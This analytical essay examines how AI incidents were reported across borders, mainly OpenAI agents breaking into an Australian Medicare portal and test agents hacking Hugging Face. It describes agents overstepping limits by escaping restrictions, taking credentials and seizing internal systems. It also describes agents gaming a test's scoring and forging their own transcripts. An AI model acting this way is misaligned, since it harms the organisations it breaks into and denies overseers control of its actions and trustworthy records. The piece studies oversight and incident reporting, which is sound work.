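The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI ran only internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. There it found a way past the public part of the site, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and statistics. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

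Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates below from the tabled documents. It uses Australian time, so it dates the break-in to June 19, while many press reports give June 18. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays *The Guardian*'s dates for when Services Australia contacted OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

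| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, around 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
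| September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and coordinator, and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| September 29 | OpenAI apologizes | 102 |

It seems that nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident in July had led it to review what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told Australia. The news took another nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office, and the government went public five days after that. OpenAI held the news for about three times as long as it took to reach the prime minister's office from the inbox, but reporting it sooner would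 not have shortened the initial 54-day delay, which was the longest.

### A break-in described as a vulnerability

OpenAI's email was five paragraphs long and signed off "Best". Several press reports made fun of the tone, including TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. A more formal sign-off would hardly have got the email read sooner, and the address and the description of the problem probably mattered more.

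OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". It wrote that one of its models had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" without a private account or password. The model had used this to read parts of internal files and settings, list other files, and create "a small test file". A careful reader could tell that the access was unauthorized, but outside security researchers describe flaws in other people's websites the same way, and they send their reports to the same kind of inbox. OpenAI could have described the same events by writing "One of our AI agents broke into your server in June", which might have prompted someone to call.

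The tabled documents suggest that the agency kept using this description. When Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" on September 14, he told them that staff were looking into "a potential vulnerability". This first internal alert was about the flaw in the server, not who had exploited it. Large agencies deal with potential vulnerabilities routinely, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said Australia had never before known a foreign company's AI to break into a government system. The documents don't prove that the wording slowed anyone down, since staff might have checked the flaw first anyway.

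OpenAI also told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (such as passwords and keys), deleted data, or kept a way back in. But Gibson reports that in its apology less than three weeks later, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that this might explain the government's alarm. How much it mattered depends on what the credentials gave access to, and OpenAI may have accurately described an unfinished review. Still, an official reading the email on September 11 would have been less worried than the facts justified.

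OpenAI did some things well. It named an affected Medicare statistics page and a data file, so the agency knew where to look. It also described what the flaw allowed and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". The Australian government could test this claim at once, whereas Anthropic had to withhold almost all the flaws it discussed in its Mythos announcement in April.

OpenAI emailed its report to an inbox that Services Australia had set up for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so they should have found it that day, but nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon. OpenAI's choice of inbox is the hardest part to explain, because the company could have reached more senior people. In December 2025 it had sent Australian officials draft media releases for joint announcements and invited them to phone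 with questions, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Its head of policy for Australia, Brent Thomas, took part in a workshop for public servants covered by IT Brief Australia. Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

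There is a fairly innocent explanation. A security team that finds a flaw in an organization's website normally writes to the address the organization publishes for such reports, which reaches the people who can fix it. The email reached the right technicians, but they had no particular reason to think about AI policy or the prime minister's week in New York, and OpenAI apparently told nobody else. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had learned to go through "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government would hear of an incident.

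### What the agency could check for itself

On Monday, September 14, the cybersecurity team began checking whether the flaw was real. Analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations center worked on it overnight, and on Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who attack an organization's systems to find weaknesses. Other staff were securing the systems during the checks.

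This took about two working days and didn't require the agency to trust OpenAI. If the flaw had not existed, checking the agency's own machines would have shown that just as clearly. As in the earlier hospital example, a claim like this is worth checking even if the agency thinks the sender is probably exaggerating, because a false alarm would have wasted only two days of a security team's time.

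Confirming the flaw showed that somebody could have got in, but not that an AI agent had done so on June 19 or what it had taken. Gallagher said the government was sure of what the agent had done only after OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Australia still relied largely on the company's records, and its explanation of them, to establish what the agent had done.

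Services Australia also could have had the briefing earlier. OpenAI had offered one in its first email, but the agency didn't contact the company for details until eleven days after finding that email. The documents also record delays by OpenAI, so the agency wasn't responsible for all of the lost time. Still, if it had replied on September 11, it might have had its answers before the prime minister flew to New York, or at least before he had to explain the incident to reporters there.

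The gaps in OpenAI's report left room for guesses about its motives. When Albanese announced the breach, he said he assumed there was a commercial reason for an AI to look into how much Australia was spending on particular medicines, which was a reasonable suspicion about a company. Five days later, OpenAI gave a more ordinary explanation. It said the question about skin medicines came from a broad collection it used to teach the model to find and interpret public information. If the government had known this by September 24, Albanese would have had less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

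### Was it reasonable for OpenAI to wait?

Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting the affected organizations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's apology likewise said that the company had wanted to give agencies a detailed account when its investigation was complete, but that it now thought it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

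OpenAI had some reason to investigate before notifying organizations, because some incidents take time to understand. It was searching around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and by early October it had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents. If it had written to all of them immediately, some would have interrupted other work unnecessarily. The other Australian cases show how this might happen. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public anyway. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether the department had meant the material to be accessible.

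A first message can also do lasting damage if it is wrong. If OpenAI had warned Services Australia in August that patient records might be gone, then withdrawn the warning in September, some patients would have remembered only the warning.

But the argument for waiting depends on the later report being better, and the extra month improved this one surprisingly little. OpenAI's email still had the credentials wrong. It also left the government unsure what the agent had done, so officials needed a briefing anyway.

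The vulnerability stayed open during those 29 days, and anyone who found it could have used it without an account or a password. They could also have had more harmful intentions than the agent, which was looking up the price of skin cream. The victim can also lose evidence during a delay, since many organizations delete their server logs after a set period. OpenAI had no way to preserve Services Australia's logs, though it could keep its own transcripts indefinitely.

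By mid-August OpenAI had documented that its agent had got into a particular portal. The company knew enough to ask the agency to examine the portal, fix the vulnerability and save its logs, while saying that it hadn't finished checking what the agent had taken. In less clear cases, such as Victoria's, a few days of investigation before writing seem defensible, though a month still looks long.

OpenAI has since accepted this view. Kwon told the inquiry it was "better to inform even with partial information", and the company says it will now notify affected parties immediately and then send regular updates. On September 7, three days before the email arrived in the tip-off inbox, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting incidents in which its models misbehave and planned to publish it within weeks.

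### Did anyone disbelieve the report?

Hardly anyone seems to have doubted that the breach happened. Services Australia began hardening its systems before it had finished checking the claim. Information Age reports that government staff later worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, which suggests they believed it. Ministers argued with OpenAI about its conduct, but never about whether the break-in had happened. According to ABC News, Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was also unacceptable.

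The claim was also easy to believe, because a company doesn't gain much by inventing a break-in at a foreign health insurer. OpenAI wasn't boasting about its model's skill either. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had not been heavily protected. After the Hugging Face announcement, critics had complained that OpenAI was turning a failure into an advertisement. In Australia, OpenAI had an interest in making the incident look small, and its one known error, about the credentials, made it look smaller than it was. This could easily have been an honest mistake, but it fits the advice to trust a company's admissions more than its reassurances.

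Australia was also fairly easy to convince. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the Australian government wants American AI companies to invest in the country. The damaged server also belonged to Services Australia, the agency that received the report, so the agency could test what OpenAI told it. It would have had nothing to test if the agent had only switched off monitoring inside OpenAI's own network. If a company in a rival state had sent the email, officials might have wondered whether it was trying to learn how they respond to intrusions. The case is good evidence that a believable report can still fail, but it gives little reason to expect that foreign governments will usually believe such reports.

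### The apology and Australia's response

Albanese announced the breach in New York after speaking to Altman by phone. Both men were there for the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese also described the breach in his speech there, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Gallagher said the government had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The government also set up a taskforce to investigate and ordered a "rapid review" by its agencies and a wider review of its IT and cybersecurity.

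The investigators have to ask whether OpenAI broke Australian law and why Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion. Albanese didn't rule out criminal charges. The agencies' failure is also uncomfortable for the government, because Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't written. Punishing OpenAI severely for reporting badly could teach other companies that reporting nothing is safer, but letting the delay pass would give them little reason to report quickly.

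OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), covers both the intrusions and its handling of them. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four affected bodies: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. By October 6, Information Age counted at least five federal and state websites. OpenAI promised to fund Australian cyber defenses and set up its own local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). It also restricted its research models' access to the network, expanded monitoring, and extended its search for past incidents back to November 2025.

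Kwon flew to Sydney to repeat the apology in person, but Altman declined to attend. Some Australians were already wary of AI. In a JWS Research survey in August, 44 percent saw it as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity, Pearlman reports.

No rule had clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. The government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. A legal duty would help avoid a repeat of the 29 days OpenAI spent investigating before it reported, provided the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident and not from the end of the investigation. The duty wouldn't by itself prevent the further nine-day delay, since a legally required report can still sit in a badly watched inbox. To prevent that, the government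 would have to name one contact point, staff it around the clock, and tell the people there whom to call.

Anthropic's conduct around the same hearing is a reason not to rely on companies' promises to report incidents quickly. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any. Two days later, Anthropic told the US State Department about its model's visa applications, which the company had known about since late September.

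## Which evidence about the Hugging Face break-in was believed abroad?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant them to work alone and without open internet access. They got around both limits, shared their discoveries with one another, and attacked Hugging Face to find help with the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

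Services Australia had little more than an email and its own server to go on. People abroad judging the Hugging Face break-in eventually had accounts from the victim, the company responsible and outside investigators. These accounts came out at different times and from parties with different interests, so we can partly see who abroad responded to which account.

### The victim published first

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, had told the police, and was working with outside forensic specialists.

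Hugging Face stores other people's files, so it had little reason to invent a break-in. It also stated what it didn't know, including which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The agents turned out to come from a developer's own test, but this didn't undermine the rest of Hugging Face's account because the company had said the question was open.

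When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so this part of the disclosure did serve its interests. Chinese media later gave it a lot of attention.

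News of the break-in spread abroad before anyone had named a culprit. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of its kind. On July 21, Thailand's computer emergency response team relayed the disclosure in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (ThaiCERT, 2026), accepting the victim's account as enough for a low-stakes warning to system administrators.

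### How two companies' records matched

OpenAI didn't suspect itself at first. It later disclosed in its technical report that on July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its research network. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again.

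Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. This overlap is probably the best evidence in the case, because the two companies had collected their records separately and one had started without knowing who was responsible. If OpenAI's agents had been innocent, it would be very hard to explain why both sets of records contained the same credentials and account.

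Foreign readers know about the match mainly from OpenAI. But Hugging Face was free to contradict OpenAI and instead backed it publicly, with a statement from its chief executive in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its program for trusted cybersecurity users and contributed to the 23-page post-mortem that, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published in late July. The first disclosure is therefore more independent than the post-mortem, though less detailed.

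### OpenAI's admission and its revisions

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack, called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described its findings as preliminary. News organizations around the world repeated the admission without adding evidence. For example, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), published the next day by the German broadcaster DW, drew on three news agencies.

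OpenAI had to correct its first account within a week. It had called one of the models "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to customers. On July 28 it explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Such corrections are normal when a company publishes before its account is complete, as OpenAI did.

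Another sentence in the announcement was more misleading. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on July 19, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack by itself.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details than OpenAI had offered, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. OpenAI presented at a security conference on August 5 and published its technical report on August 26.

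The most believable parts of that report are the ones that embarrass OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. These admissions fit poorly with the suspicion that OpenAI was using the incident as an advertisement.

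OpenAI's claims about its safeguards deserve more caution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It also says that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Both claims may be right, but they reassure customers, and OpenAI did the tests itself. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so its support is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

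### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. Fortune (2026) counted 91 pages in the researchers' report and 37 in OpenAI's.

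Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on their message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what a single agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

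OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, powered the other 5%.

The investigators also explained the attack differently from OpenAI, which had said in July that the agents were after the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to work out the answers and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and their messages show them looking for a way to fool the scoring program. OpenAI's August summary partly supports this conclusion, since it reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer.

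OpenAI's most valuable concession was probably giving the investigators a second, larger set of transcripts. At first it gave them about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

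They then tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that they had records of a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be off by about six percentage points. Still, the test does much to solve Milgrom's problem of the seller who can't prove that he has reported everything he knows. The test isn't fully independent of OpenAI, which supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but the company would have had to remove traces from both sets to hide a large group of agents.

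Governments usually worry that a company will edit its logs, but here the AI agents could also have tampered with the evidence. The agents had researched ways to fake their own transcripts, and the investigators found faked entries in over 7% of those transcripts. The successful fakes they found were all small, obvious trials. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to its systems, so the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered some messages.

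A person couldn't have read all the transcripts in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of the model lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A second team using a different developer's model could check for this if OpenAI let the team see the transcripts.

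METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the investigation, a benefit METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. It also limited the investigators to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. On the public report's first page, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They stand by their conclusions but admit that they considered how the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

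### China accepted the facts and drew its own lessons

Both August reports also appeared in Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. METR's Chinese pages carry a notice that an AI translated them, that they may contain errors, and that readers should consult the English original if anything is unclear. AI translation is a quick, inexpensive way to reach readers, but a government that wanted to rely on a particular sentence would still need its own translator.

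*Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published an article on August 29 that drew heavily on both reports and on Western coverage. The article repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning for the company and the world, and stressed that no human had told the agents to attack, but it proposed no policies. ChinaTalk found the article's language strong but neutral and technical, and thought it remarkable that a state-directed paper had given so much space to a story with little connection to China.

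Chinese commentators disagreed about what to learn from the incident. Some treated it as a victory for Chinese technology. State-led channels on the social network Weibo used hashtags to promote the claims that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had sought help from a Chinese one. Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better at cyber defense than American ones. Xinhua wrote that Z.ai's model had "saved the day".

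This part of the story had the weakest evidence. Hugging Face originally said it had used GLM-5.2 to analyze its logs after its systems detected the attack. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, later told CNBC that the model had also helped contain the attack quickly, which gave Xinhua some excuse. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who read both August reports closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided any significant real-time defense.

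Chinese security specialists were more interested in the agents. In July, Zhou Hongwei, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, remarked on the agents' persistence, saying that a human hacker might give up after several hundred failures but an agent won't. He thought the main lesson for Chinese companies was to have models they could run and control themselves, whether or not Chinese models beat American ones. He also asked for stricter disclosure that separates confirmed facts from speculation and unsupported claims, because AI can now produce professional-looking technical analyses that are wrong. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry, argued that defenders would have to use AI against AI and treat every agent as a possible insider threat.

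On August 30, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic and American AI politics. The channel accused the United States of calling cheap, open Chinese models safety threats when they were just competition, and asked for a scientific definition of a safety threat that both sides could accept. A government that shares this view can accept every fact in an American incident report and still reject the American judgment of what those facts mean.

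None of the Chinese responses ChinaTalk describes is a formal statement by a minister or regulator. State media and ministry-affiliated researchers are close to the government, but their publications don't show what officials said to one another before the US-China talks that autumn.

Chinese media also had obvious reasons to believe this report. An American company was admitting that it had lost control of its agents, and the story made a Chinese model look good. The report accused nobody in China and asked nothing of Beijing. When Anthropic accused a Chinese state group of hacking in 2025, Beijing admitted nothing. I infer from this contrast that the Hugging Face case is weak evidence of how China would receive a report that blamed a Chinese actor or asked China to restrict its own models.

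Some coverage of the findings contained errors. ChinaTalk wrote that OpenAI had launched about 1,200 agents, but that is the number that used the message board. It also said that no agent had considered its actions unethical, although OpenAI had published reasoning in which an agent called the hacking "clearly unethical" and refused to join. A specialist newsletter made these mistakes within days, so a ministry briefing based on such coverage could probably repeat them.

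### The European Commission wanted more

The European Commission heard about the break-in directly from OpenAI. On July 31, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their incidents privately before they became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI reported it, so the official presumably meant that OpenAI's role was not yet public. OpenAI found the connection on July 20 and announced it on July 21, so if the official was right, the Commission knew of it within about a day.

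A few weeks later, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. The EU had a regulator for frontier models, whose enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2. OpenAI also knew that the Hugging Face break-in would become public anyway. Either could explain the difference, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Commission officials never publicly doubted that the break-in had happened, but they complained that they didn't know enough about it. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

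The dates of the EU's requests to developers are less clear. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24, while *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents to October. These may be two separate rounds. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

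Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, which it is in the everyday sense, but in early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales, though lawyers still dispute whether the rules cover a model that OpenAI tested but never released.

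According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, one thing the Commission wanted to know was whether the break-ins had hit any organizations based in the EU, which any foreign government would ask early on. If the October date is right, the Commission was still asking more than a month after OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published 128 pages on the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's technical report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1", which may protect that organization but doesn't help an official work out whether it is European.

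OpenAI has also filed an EU incident report about a separate case, in which its agents took over a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed.

### Who responded to which evidence?

The dates give some idea of what persuaded each audience, because nobody can have relied on a report that didn't exist yet.

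| Audience | Response | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | Relays the news on July 21 | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Zhou Hongwei | Comments on the case in July | The disclosure and OpenAI's admission |
| European Commission | Says on July 31 that it is in talks with OpenAI | Private briefings and everything published in July |
| *Science and Technology Daily* | Publishes a detailed article on August 29 | All of the above and both August reports |

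By the end of July, at least three foreign audiences were treating the break-in as real, so the independent investigation wasn't what convinced them. I think the victim's disclosure and OpenAI's admission together convinced them, because the two companies had different interests and either could have exposed the other. I'm inferring this from the timing, since none of these audiences explained what had persuaded them.

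The August reports seem to have affected what people abroad could say about the size and causes of the attack. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because they came out on the same day, *Science and Technology Daily* used both, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report. They also often interpret the same logs, so their agreement adds little evidence.

I suspect OpenAI's own admission carried more weight in China than METR's independence. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing sees the Western discussion of AI safety as captured by companies like Anthropic and useful to Washington. A reader with that view may regard METR and Redwood as part of the same community, but has no reason to think OpenAI would falsely accuse itself. For the Commission, the private briefings probably mattered most, because it was in talks with both companies before the longer reports came out.

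Those who believed the account didn't necessarily do much in response. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passed on recommendations such as stronger logins and tighter limits on outgoing connections, citing an American trade publication. In ChinaTalk's view, the Chinese government understood the threat but didn't yet feel much urgency.

### What the investigations left out

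OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's network, the company's internal investigation, and its planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims.

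The evidence leaves out what a foreign regulator would most want to examine. The investigators could describe what the agents did in July, but they had no mandate to find out why OpenAI's staff hadn't acted on the warnings in May and June. OpenAI has said that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, and that it is still reviewing what went wrong. OpenAI also removed some information about how it trained the research model, which might help explain the agents' behavior. A foreign laboratory couldn't easily repeat the test either, because OpenAI stopped running the model on July 25 and locked it away.

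In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Zaheed Kara writes that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope "left important questions unanswered". California officials said the Hugging Face case didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Kara wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and to specify which data developers must preserve.

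Wijk and colleagues had given part of an answer three weeks earlier. They argued that it was very valuable to bring in outsiders while the company was still investigating, and that OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. That is a fair defense of what they achieved, and a slower official inquiry might have missed some of it. But it doesn't answer Kara's complaint about what they couldn't examine, and METR doesn't seem to think occasional invitations are enough. The Decoder reports that after the break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

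The investigators' worry about discouraging other companies supports Kara's case for a legal requirement, because investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about that.

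## What should a cross-border incident report disclose, and what can it hold back?

A company usually has to write to a foreign government long before any outside investigator arrives. It must choose which evidence to send, and some of the most convincing evidence is also the hardest to release.

### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What a foreign official can check | How it can mislead | Cost of releasing it |
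|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statement | Whether it fits facts already known | The author chooses the words and the omissions | Little, apart from legal risk |
| Selected transcripts | What the agent did in those runs | The company picks the runs | Staff time to remove secrets and personal data |
| Raw logs | The order of events, and gaps in the record | Someone may have edited them or left some out | High, since they can contain passwords and working attack methods |
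| Indicators of compromise | Whether the same traces appear in domestic systems | Someone could plant them, and innocent users may share an address | Moderate, since attackers learn what gave them away |
| Reproduction of the behavior | Whether the model can do it | The company may report only the successful runs | High, since the tester needs the model and a sealed environment |
| Confirmation by the victim | Whether a second set of records agrees | The victim may be repeating the company's account | Embarrassment for the victim |
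| Measured harm | Counts of records, hours or money lost | The company chooses what to count, and some harm appears late | Low, but counting takes time |

A summary is more useful when its details are specific enough to be proven wrong. The State Department can check a claim of "nineteen visa applications in August" by counting the applications, but it has no similar way to check "little impact."

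An official who receives transcripts should ask how many there were and how the company chose which ones to share. A ministry that received only the first, smaller set from the Hugging Face investigation, without a description of the search that produced it, could easily have mistaken it for the whole record.

Raw logs are hard to fake because their timestamps have to match records on other people's machines. But few ministries could read them all, so a complete extract from a short period may be better. If the company discloses every command its agent sent to a hospital's server between 4 and 5 a.m., the hospital can check the list against its own logs for missing commands.

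Indicators of compromise are probably the most useful details to disclose to a foreign government, which can search for them at home without trusting anyone. They go out of date quickly, though, because an agent may use a rented server whose address belongs to somebody else a week later. Finding no match is also weak evidence of safety if the victim has already deleted its logs.

A company that reproduces the behavior should report how many times it tried. If an agent breaks in on 5% of attempts, a foreign laboratory that tries 10 times has a 60% chance of seeing no break-ins (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6) and may wrongly conclude that the company exaggerated. The laboratory would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

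Victims can confirm things the company can't know. Anthropic could count the visa applications its model had sent, but only the State Department could confirm what had happened to them. Victims also have their own interests. A bank, for example, might prefer that its customers not hear about a break-in.

Measured harm is easy to compare between countries but reveals little about near misses, where it is zero. It also works badly for harms that build up slowly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that when many chatbot conversations seem to damage people's mental health, nobody can tell whether the harm in a single conversation would have happened without the AI.

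### What existing templates ask for

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover what happened, the harm and who suffered it, the economic sector, and the system's data, model and task. Countries can adapt it to their own laws. The shared criteria help an official in one country compare a case with similar ones elsewhere. But the framework is mainly for classifying incidents, and even when a company fills it in correctly, the official still has only the company's word for the answers.

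Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* is about the institution that collects the forms. It sets out seven choices for whoever builds one:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights incidents;
- how far the risk has to develop, from a hazard to actual harm;
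- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who learns the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does afterwards.

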